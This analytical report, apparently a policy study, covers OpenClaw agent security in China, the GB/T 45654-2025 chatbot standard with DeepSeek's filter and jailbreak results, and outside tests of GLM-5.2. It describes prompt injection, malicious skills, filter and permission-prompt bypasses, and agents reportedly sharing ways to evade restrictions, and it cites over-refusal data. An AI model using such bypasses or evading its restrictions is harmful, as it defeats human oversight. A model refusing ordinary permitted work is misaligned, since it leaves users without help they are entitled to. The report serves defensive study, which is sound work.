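*ASTELD* (2026), which reports the first two counts, attributes 354 skills to the most active account, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* attributes 677 to it. The companies may have searched at different times or counted new versions of a skill separately. On the first two counts, between about 8% and 12% of the skills were malicious, but these percentages don't show how many people installed the malicious skills.

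OpenClaw later began checking skills with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many virus scanners. *ASTELD* calls this fundamentally insufficient, because a skill can give harmful instructions in plain language and contain no malicious code. The criticism holds for such skills, but many skills in the ClawHavoc campaign installed ordinary malware, which scanners are designed to detect.

### The warnings of 2026

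| Date | Who issued it | Main warning or advice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | NVDB, MIIT's vulnerability platform | Close unnecessary internet access; check permissions, passwords and keys |
| 10 March | CNCERT/CC | Strengthen network controls; use trusted plugins; install patches |
| 11 March | NVDB | Six "dos" and six "don'ts" for users |
| 12 March | National industrial information security centre | In principle, grant no system-level rights; never connect OpenClaw directly to industrial control networks |
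| 13 March | Ministry of Public Security's notification centre | Default settings leave many installations open to the internet without authentication |
| 22 March | CNCERT/CC and the Cyberspace Security Association | Use a separate device or virtual machine; keep sensitive personal data out |
| 1 September | Wang Lihong, CAC | Attackers could use high-privilege agents to enter networks and steal information |
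| 17 September | Ministry of State Security | Groups of agents can teach one another to evade restrictions |

CNCERT/CC's alert of 10 March criticised OpenClaw's default security settings, which China Daily (2026) calls "extremely fragile" and The Hacker News (2026) calls "inherently weak". Zhang (2026) reports in *Chinese cybersecurity agency warns of risks in OpenClaw AI agent software* that the centre named four dangers: hidden instructions on web pages, misunderstood commands that delete data, malicious plugins and known software flaws. The first two arise from the language model. The centre also advised users to disable automatic updates but install security patches promptly, according to CGTN (2026).

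The next day's list, the most practical of the warnings, covered offices, IT operations, personal assistants and financial trading, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). In the full text, the NVDB told users to run the latest official version, keep the agent off the public internet, avoid administrator accounts and require confirmation before the agent deletes files or sends data. It advised against skills that prompt the user to download a ZIP file, run a shell script or enter a password. For trading, it recommended human review and a way to stop an agent that keeps placing orders.

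The list also told users not to read untrusted documents or open unfamiliar links. This advice is hard to follow because people install OpenClaw partly to have it read web pages and emails for them. Agent providers and security vendors helped write the list, which suggests using antivirus software and other security tools as additional protection.

Institutions turned the advice into checks that users could make themselves. In *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences told users to check whether OpenClaw's default port was open to the campus network, turn on authentication and replace access keys that OpenClaw had stored in plain text. Under the guidelines of 22 March, cloud providers should also assess the security of their services and protect their supply chains (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*).

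#### Limits on government and bank use

The public warnings were advice, but some employers received stricter private instructions. *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, reports that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees also could not install it on personal phones that used the company's network. Other notices required only prior approval, so the "ban" in the Tom's Hardware headline is too broad.

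Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and the two government bodies it asked did not immediately reply. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). The People's Bank of China publicly called for a "proactive yet prudent" approach to AI in finance that same week, but this general statement did not ban OpenClaw.

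The restrictions and the subsidies are compatible if officials want agents to spread but not on computers that hold state or banking data. Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026) shows the same approach in industry, where companies may use OpenClaw in an isolated zone but must keep it off the networks that control machinery.

#### Later statements

Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, said at a press conference on 1 September that AI was moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that the danger was moving from harmful content to autonomous action. Agents such as OpenClaw have system-level permissions and can run commands and use files and tools across networks. According to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), Wang said that an attacker who exploits such an agent could use it to cross a network's boundary,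 attack others or spy on its owner. Wang added that many skills had confirmed security risks.

Agents were one of five AI risks in the speech. Another was "technological hegemony". Global Times reports that Wang Lihong, under this heading, accused some countries of producing false test reports to discredit foreign models. The published accounts describe risks but mention no new duties for companies that provide agents.

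The Ministry of State Security's September warning concerned a different kind of case, in which no outside attacker had tricked the agents. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents reportedly turned a German programmers' wiki into a message board during tests in May and June and shared ways around their restrictions.

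OpenClaw's foreign origin alone does not explain the warnings. Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA) published similar concerns in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), and *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, by the security company Trend Micro, argues that the risks affect all agents. China's July warning about Claude Code was different because it alleged that the tool secretly tracked users. Anthropic maintained that the feature was necessary for security, according to Hale's *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026).

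### Who found the flaws and who could fix them

The industrial centre counted more than 80 known OpenClaw flaws on 12 March. By 11 May, the project had published more than 535 security advisories on GitHub, according to 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026). The two figures may measure different things. A large number of advisories also shows that people are examining the code and that the maintainers disclose what they find.

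360 claimed several of the discoveries. CnTechPost's *Chinese cybersecurity firm 360 uncovers high-severity vulnerability in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that on 30 March the company announced a severe flaw in the part of OpenClaw version 2026.3.13 that processes media. 360 said it had advised the developers on a fix and that more than 170,000 publicly accessible installations were at risk. An outsider would need to know which versions those installations were running to check that figure.

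The May report lists 23 flaws that 360 found with its own AI system, four in OpenClaw and 19 in ten related AI agents. It rates two as critical, ten as high and eleven as medium. Only one is labelled "prompt injection". Most of the others are familiar kinds of software flaw, such as missing access checks or ways to run commands remotely.

360 says it reported all 23 flaws to the vendors and developers. It lists each flaw's number in the CNNVD database but does not say which ones have been repaired, so the list doesn't show how many users are still exposed.

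OpenClaw's maintainers can publish a corrected version, but some Chinese products include their own copy of OpenClaw. The developers of those products must add the correction, test it and release their own update. 360 found an enterprise product whose latest version still contained an old OpenClaw flaw that let outsiders bypass authentication. If a company has changed its copy heavily, an update from the original project may break its features.

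360 also had a security failure in the same market when it accidentally included a private key in the installer for its AI assistant, Security Claw. A server uses such a key to prove its identity, so anyone who copied it could impersonate addresses under one of 360's web domains. In *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026), DomainTools confirmed that the key was genuine and found that 360 obtained a replacement certificate on 16 March, four days after the original certificate became valid.

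DomainTools warned that attackers might intercept conversations or send users false updates. According to the cryptocurrency site Coinlive, 360 replied that the domain only pointed to the user's own computer and that the company had revoked the certificate after researchers reported the leak. If 360 is right about the domain, an attacker would first have had to redirect the user's traffic, which makes the danger much smaller than DomainTools suggests.

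### Reporting a flaw in a project maintained abroad

In practice, the 2021 rules don't require OpenClaw's maintainers abroad to report to MIIT, but a Chinese company that builds OpenClaw into its product is a provider of that product. If its engineers find a flaw in the OpenClaw code, the company must tell the maintainers immediately, report to MIIT within two days and promptly repair its own product, even if the maintainers have not yet released a general fix. Telling only the maintainers would put the company in the same position as Alibaba Cloud after Log4j.

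The duty is less clear for a cloud company that offers a button for installing an unmodified copy. It may count as the provider of the installation package or as the operator of the server. According to the law firm Reed Smith, companies that offer agents to customers may also have to file their algorithms and AI services with regulators.

An independent researcher in China may report an unpublished flaw to the OpenClaw maintainers, because the ban on sharing such details abroad does not apply to reports to a product's maker. The researcher needs to use a private channel, because anyone can read an ordinary bug report or proposed code change on GitHub, and posting one could amount to publishing the flaw before the maintainers fix it.

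Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, says in Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* that Chinese law forces researchers to disclose flaws to security agencies. However, the 2021 rules only encourage independent researchers to report them. The difference matters little for the 23 flaws 360 found, because the company submitted them to the CNNVD, the Ministry of State Security's vulnerability database. 360 does not say whether the vendors had fixed the flaws before it submitted them.

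### Safeguards in the Chinese versions

Wang and colleagues, who work at Xidian University and the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom, ran 205 test cases on OpenClaw and the five Chinese versions. The cases covered 13 stages of an attack, from gathering information to stealing data or disrupting a system.

| Product | Where it runs | Attacks that succeeded | Flaws on 360's list |
|---|---|---|---|
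| QClaw (Tencent) | User's computer | 54.9% | 1 |
| AutoClaw (Zhipu AI) | User's computer | 49.5% | 1 |
| KimiClaw (Moonshot AI) | Cloud or user's computer | 40.8% | Not examined |
| ArkClaw (Volcano Engine) | Cloud | 29.6% | Not examined |
| OpenClaw | User's computer | 19.4% | 4 |
| MaxClaw (MiniMax) | Cloud | 16.0% | Not examined |

The products in the table used different models, so the results can't be used to rank their safeguards. OpenClaw, for example, was tested with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and QClaw with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The totals also include requests that an owner might have good reason to make, such as listing a computer's network connections. But harmless requests don't explain all of QClaw's result, because it also carried out 80% of the attempts to send data out, while OpenClaw, KimiClaw and MaxClaw carried out none.

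Running the same model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw succeeded in 8% of attempts to move from one computer to others on the network, while KimiClaw succeeded in 67%. These percentages are consistent with one and eight successes in 12 attempts each, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the software around the model, which in KimiClaw is more permissive and allows longer chains of actions.

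KimiClaw has a filter that blocks messages containing certain words, such as the locations of sensitive system files. It can stop an obvious request, but a user can describe the same file in other words. Wang and colleagues describe the filter as checking the user's messages, so it may not catch an instruction that the agent later reads on a web page.

QClaw relies on a sandbox from Tencent's PC security software to limit which parts of the computer the agent can reach. The sandbox can protect the rest of the machine even when the agent obeys an attacker, so the 54.9% figure doesn't measure how much damage would spread beyond the sandbox. The sandbox can't protect documents in a folder that the user has opened to the agent. The consultant who lost his files needed a backup or a confirmation request before deletion. A cloud agent's mistakes don't affect the user's own computer unless the user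 connects the two, but the agent can still leak whatever the user uploads.

Permission prompts can also fail. 360 found that OpenClaw checked whether the user had approved a script but not whether someone had changed it since. An attacker could replace an approved script with a harmful one. A fix can make OpenClaw compare the current script with the approved version, but users may still approve requests without reading them.

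One independently written agent that 360 tested had a similar gap in its plugin review. The agent scanned each skill before activating it, but its backup-restore function could later overwrite the skill's program without another scan.

Tom's Hardware reports that CAICT planned to start trials of trustworthiness standards for agents such as OpenClaw in late March. To measure the vendors' safeguards, testers would have to run each product with the same model, once with the safeguards on and once with them off, and record which actions reached real files or outside networks.

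## The filters and refusal tests required of public chatbots

Vendors of AI agents largely choose their own safeguards, which is one reason the Chinese versions of OpenClaw behaved so differently in tests. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have less freedom. Since 1 November 2025, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 has set out how they should filter training data, how many test questions they should ask the model and how often it may fail.

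China's market regulator and its standards administration issued the standard on 25 April 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the final text. The drafting organisations included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, CNCERT/CC and several companies that must meet the standard, among them Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

### Legal force and filing with the CAC

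The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, and a standards seller's catalogue lists *GB/T 45654-2025* as one. Missing one of its thresholds is therefore not an offence in itself. The binding rules are the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which require services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the CAC.

According to its introduction, the standard supports this filing work. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* described an earlier draft as a supporting document that makes the measures more specific and practical. A company could in theory ignore the standard, but would then have to convince the CAC in another way that its service is safe.

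Sabio (2026) describes the filing and registration rules in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide on the website of a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject. A company that develops, fine-tunes or hosts its own model for the public must file it. A company whose app only calls a model that someone else has already filed goes through a simpler registration. Tools used only by a company's own employees generally need neither, so a hospital that runs DeepSeek on Ollama for its staff would normally fall outside the system.

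By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these are not counts of models or companies.

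The CAC also requires apps to display the name and filing number of the model they use. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in an app could use this information to identify whose model it runs on. The CAC's notice does not include test scores, however, so the public can see from a filing number that a service went through the procedure but not how well it did.

### The harms on the list

The standard lists 31 types of harmful content in five groups:

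| Group | Types | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting the state; harming national security or the national image; separatism; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; other content banned by law |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other |
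| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medicine or finance | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers; answers that are no help to the user |

The list has no separate entry for instructions on making a weapon or breaking into a computer. A tester would have to place such an answer under terrorism, danger to health or content banned by law.

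### What a company has to test

The thresholds are unusually exact for a document of this kind:

| What the company checks | Minimum amount | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
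| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions judged by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 harms |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

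The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update every week. The list must have at least 200 keywords for each of the eight violations of socialist core values and 100 for each type of discrimination. The general question bank needs at least 50 questions for each of these 17 harms and 20 for each of the other 14. The company should update the question banks every month.

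The 90% mark applies to the model's text before any further processing, so a company can't pass by putting a strict output filter behind a model that readily produces harmful answers.

The limit on refusals also prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing every question about politics or ethnicity. Such a chatbot would produce little forbidden content, but it would be useless for many ordinary purposes. The questions a chatbot has to answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Refusing to say which ethnic groups live in Yunnan, for example, would count against it.

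After launch, the company must screen what users type and announce that it will suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited content. It must employ monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service, accept complaints from the public and set a time limit for handling them. It must also repeat its safety assessment after an important update to the model.

According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a separate emergency guide from September 2025 tells providers to immediately notify the authorities of certain serious incidents, such as large data leaks or grave violations of socialist core values. The duty applies if the problem occurs five times within 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or may harm society.

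### What the standard requires on vulnerabilities and attacks

The standard also covers hacking, but more briefly. Companies must regularly audit the code and frameworks they use, fix the vulnerabilities they find and check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make it misbehave. They must keep the systems that train the model separate from those that serve it. They must also monitor input continuously to prevent injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks.

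None of these duties has a pass mark. To assess how a company monitors attacks, a reviewer checks its documents for a monitoring system, a method of detecting malicious input, and logs. The reviewer doesn't have to attack the chatbot. A company whose detector misses half of all prompt injections could therefore satisfy this part of the assessment if its documents show all three.

The standard sets stricter requirements for models that run on a user's own device, such as a phone. The provider must include a keyword filter on the device, update the filter when the device is online and push patches for vulnerabilities. These rules give phone users some of the protection that people lose when they download an open-weight model themselves. The rules don't apply to a hobbyist who downloads the same model from Hugging Face, because no provider is running a service for that user.

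### How a service filters questions and answers

A typical service trains its model to refuse certain requests and also filters both the user's message and the model's answer. The standard lists keywords and classification models as ways to check them.

A keyword filter is fast and needs little computing power, but it ignores context, so it may block a history question about a bombing. A classification model processes the whole text, so it can make finer distinctions, but it needs more computing power and also makes mistakes.

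Alibaba's Qwen team released a family of such classifiers, described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). The team trained them on more than 1.19 million examples. Some came in pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifiers would not learn to treat "make" as a sign of danger.

Qwen3Guard sorts a prompt or an answer into safe, unsafe or controversial, and labels the type of harm. The types include violence, non-violent crime such as hacking, self-harm, politically sensitive falsehoods and, for prompts only, jailbreaks. The company that deploys it decides whether to block controversial text (strict mode) or let it through (loose mode). One version checks the complete text, and another checks an answer while the model is writing it, so the service can stop it partway through.

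The team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses harmful text or flags harmless text. A perfect classifier scores 100. The largest version averaged 90.0 on English prompts and 85.1 on Chinese ones. These averages somewhat overstate the accuracy a company could expect, because the team used the better of the two modes for each data set, while a company has to choose a mode before it knows what users will type.

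The gap between classifiers was widest on politics. On the team's own set of politically sensitive Chinese prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 in strict mode. The best of seven rival classifiers scored 48.3, and the other six scored below 20. The test favours Qwen3Guard because the rivals use other definitions of harm, but it suggests that a company in China can't rely on a foreign filter to catch what the regulator wants caught.

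The team also used the classifier to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, and the results show why a limit on refusals is necessary. When the team rewarded the model only for answers that Qwen3Guard classified as safe, a different classifier rated 100% of its answers safe in the mode without step-by-step reasoning, but its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, 98.1% of answers were still rated safe and the refusal rate was only 5.3%. The first model could do very well on the standard's content test and on the questions a model must refuse, but would probably fail on the questions a model must answer.

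### DeepSeek's R1 with and without its filter

DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is especially useful here because it compares the model with and without the filter that DeepSeek put around it. DeepSeek calls this filter a risk control system. As the paper describes it, it works in two steps:

1. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If nothing matches, the conversation continues.
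2. If something matches, the software sends the message and the answer to another DeepSeek model, V3, with a prompt that sets out 11 safety rules. V3 judges whether the answer breaks any of them, and the system decides on that basis whether to retract the exchange.

The rules cover matters such as discrimination, advice on crime, invented private data and compliance with local laws. The first rule is a warning to V3 that users may have manipulated the model through role-play or other jailbreaks.

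This design saves computing power because V3 reviews only the conversations that the keyword list flags, but a harmful request containing none of the keywords would escape review. DeepSeek published the review prompt in full but not the keyword list, so outsiders can reproduce only the V3 review.

For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on 28 types of harm. It then attached jailbreak instructions, drawn at random from a collection of 2,232, and asked the questions again. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers, and DeepSeek reports that GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human judges in more than 95% of sampled cases.

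| | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreak | Refusals, plain questions | Refusals, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |

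Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to most of the jailbreak prompts, while the filtered service did so for about one in 23. The filtered service also gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain questions, probably because jailbreak instructions often contain suspicious wording that the keyword list catches.

The filter also raised the refusal rate on the plain questions from 5.6% to 27.3%. DeepSeek would have preferred safe, informative answers to many of these questions. Because they all touched on some risk, the test doesn't measure how often the filter blocks everyday questions, which the standard's 5% limit is meant to control.

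The paper also reports R1's results on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. R1 scored 89.3% for safety with the filter and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributes the low score largely to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics, so the score doesn't show how often R1 helped with requests for weapons.

DeepSeek tested its own product, but independent research supports its less favorable results, which concern the open model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the open model responded harmfully to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts and shows some evidence that it was much less safe than V3. R1 could also write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on models from Google and Meta. There is no comparable independent test of the filtered service. DeepSeek's figures describe the service in early 2025, and the company may have changed the filter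 since.

DeepSeek advises anyone who builds a service on R1 to add a similar filter.

### What a pass mark establishes

If a jailbreak succeeds 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 60 attempts, it is about 95%.

The standard's refusal test also allows a 5% failure rate, so two very different chatbots could pass. One has a 5% chance of answering any forbidden question each time someone asks it. The other always answers the same 5% of forbidden questions and always refuses the rest. Each would answer about 15 of the 300 test questions.

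Suppose Chatbot A has a 5% chance of answering a forbidden question each time it is asked. Someone who asks the same question 20 times then has a 64% chance of getting an answer. Chatbot B answers 5% of forbidden questions the first time and refuses the rest however often they are asked. Testers can't distinguish the two chatbots unless they repeat questions, which the standard doesn't require.

Real attackers also change the wording, so their attempts are neither identical nor fully independent. Ten variants that rely on the same trick may all fail together. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts.

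The rule on suspending users helps against repeated attempts. If the service suspended the attacker in this example after five attempts, their chance of success would fall from 64% to about 23%. But the company chooses the limit, and the service can count only the messages it recognises as prohibited. The attacker may also have more than one account.

If the 4.3% failure rate of DeepSeek's filtered service held for every jailbreak prompt, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed about 58% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the 4.3% is an average over many questions and jailbreaks, some of which probably never work.

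Passing the general content test still rules out a model with little or no safety training. If 900 of 1,000 answers to randomly chosen questions are acceptable, the company can be 95% confident that the model would answer at least 88% of the whole question bank acceptably.

The overall score is a weaker measure of how a model handles any particular harm. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain only 20 on danger to people's health. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, so a model could fail all ten and lose only one percentage point.

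The company also writes its own question bank. The standard suggests using risky test questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but does not require a separate set of questions the model has never seen. A high score may therefore partly reflect the model's earlier exposure to the test questions.

The question bank also does not have to contain any jailbreaks, and a model's score on plain questions is a poor guide to how safely it responds to jailbreaks. In DeepSeek's test, 22.0% of GPT-4o's answers to plain questions were unsafe, compared with 25.2% for R1 without its filter. With jailbreaks, the shares rose to 30.4% for GPT-4o and 85.9% for R1.

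### The case for the regime and the main objection

The best argument for the Chinese system is that it makes a very large number of services meet a tested minimum before launch. Safety work costs money and rarely attracts customers, so a small company might otherwise put a downloaded model online without any filter. DeepSeek's figures show how unsafe that could be. The standard lists what such a company should build and measure, and the filing procedure gives it a reason to do so.

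The authorities also enforce the system to some extent. The law firm Merits & Tree reports in its July 2026 newsletter that the first phase of a CAC campaign against the misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. There were more than ten times as many offending products as filed services, which suggests that the campaign reached well beyond filed services and that many products had been breaking the rules.

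CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Companies under that pressure could easily neglect the monthly updates to the question banks and the new assessment after each important update.

The more basic objection is that the regime measures how a chatbot answers ordinary questions much more closely than how well it resists attack. The standard sets numbers for keywords, questions and refusals, but leaves attack detection to a document review. Enforcement has had the same emphasis. Mondaq reports that local penalties mostly concern content management and filing. It gives the example of Zhumengdao, a companion app whose operator Shanghai officials summoned in June 2025 because the app's virtual characters produced vulgar content.

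The objection is persuasive about testing, but content filters can still stop some attacks. DeepSeek's filter used keywords and a content review, the same kinds of tool that the standard calls for, and it stopped most of the jailbreaks in the company's test. However, a company whose filter stops hardly any jailbreaks could pass the standard's assessment.

A jailbreak test would not be hard to add to the standard. DeepSeek has already run one on its own service, and outside evaluators in the United States attack Chinese models in their tests. Voluntary certification could include one too. The standard could, for example, require testers to make 20 varied attempts at each forbidden request and report the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

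## GLM-5.2 under test by outside evaluators

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight language model that the Beijing company Z.ai released for download on 16 June 2026. Two outside organisations, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the non-profit SaferAI, have tested how well it can help with cyberattacks and how often it refuses to.

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and the company has released GLM models since 2021. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 but a market value of about $65 billion by July 2026, six months after it listed in Hong Kong.

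Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* reports that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service got GLM-5.2 on Saturday 13 June, three days before everyone else. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that the early release came one day after the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's strongest models. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie called Anthropic's withdrawal of the models "deeply regrettable" and repeated the company's commitment to open source, according to DIGIT. No government or company can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. That appeals to customers outside the United States, but it also means Z.ai can't take the model back from someone who misuses it.

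### How CAISI ran the model

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. To make sure its setup did not weaken the model, CAISI followed Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. For the mathematics tests it used a prompt that Z.ai supplies, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

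CAISI tested the US models in two set-ups. It measured capabilities using versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the companies' external filters switched off. It measured safeguards using Opus 4.8, two older Opus models and GPT-5.5 with the filters on, as the public gets them. It ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, without external filters, which is how they run unless the host adds some. All the models kept their refusal training.

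### What GLM-5.2 can do

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | Not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
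| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025: advanced school mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points based on how far it gets, from crashing the program to running its own commands.

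GLM-5.2 matches the US models on science and mathematics but is far behind them on ExploitBench and PortBench. All five models score close to full marks on the mathematics test, so that test can't distinguish between them. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, so no developer can have trained a model on its answers. GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had placed its coding ability roughly between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

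CAISI compares models across many tests by placing them on one scale using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On the published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. If one model solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty, a model 400 points higher should solve about 91% of them.

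On this scale, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. On a separate scale for cyber tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data note from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a longer lag, but that estimate is for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and uses a different index, so the two estimates don't show that the gap grew.

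Security companies have also tested GLM-5.2, and eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports their results. Semgrep measured how well models find a flaw that lets a user open someone else's data by changing a reference in a request, like the conversation number in the earlier example. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, and Semgrep's own product scored 53% to 61%. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 puzzles and Graphistry's own tool running Claude Opus solved 35, a difference small enough to be chance.

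A high score doesn't mean attackers already get good results. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-written attack code researchers have found in real use isn't "that good right now" (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*).

### When it refuses

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 complied with a small share of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, chose the one that worked best on each model, and used it to repeat the requests. GLM-5.2 still refused most of them, and its answers often contained less useful detail than without the jailbreak.

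By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks. The model could exchange up to 300 messages while it built an attack. CAISI attributes the lack of refusals to safeguards that respond to overtly malicious wording but don't fully prevent help with the same kind of work when that wording is missing.

SaferAI's results fit this explanation. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber and dual-use biology, which serves both medicine and weapons. SaferAI put the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on such tasks. This result and the finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests can both be true, because the latter concerns questions that announce a bad purpose.

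Both of CAISI's cyber samples are small. At 95% confidence, a model that refused none of the ten tasks could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 26%. If a model complied with two of the 30 malicious requests, its true compliance rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. The samples are large enough to show that GLM-5.2 treats the two kinds of request differently, but too small to rank models with similar scores precisely.

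The harm from GLM-5.2's missing refusals depends on who is using the model. Security staff also build attacks, to prove that a flaw is real or to test a patch, and a model that refuses them is less useful for defence. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark on that model. A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are and give security staff wider access. Z.ai can't do this for downloaded copies of GLM-5.2, so it has to train the model to respond to a hospital's security team and a criminal in the same way.

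In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the US models. CAISI scored whether an answer complied and how detailed it was, but not whether it was correct. A detailed answer full of mistakes would therefore count as a safeguard failure, even though it might be useless. The biology scores alone can't establish how much danger GLM-5.2 adds.

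### Hidden instructions, and the comparison with DeepSeek

CAISI also tested prompt injection against agents, which it calls agent hijacking. The model worked in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents, much like the hotel example with its hidden instruction. CAISI took 31 attack texts from public sources and used separate practice cases to choose the best one for each model and task. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

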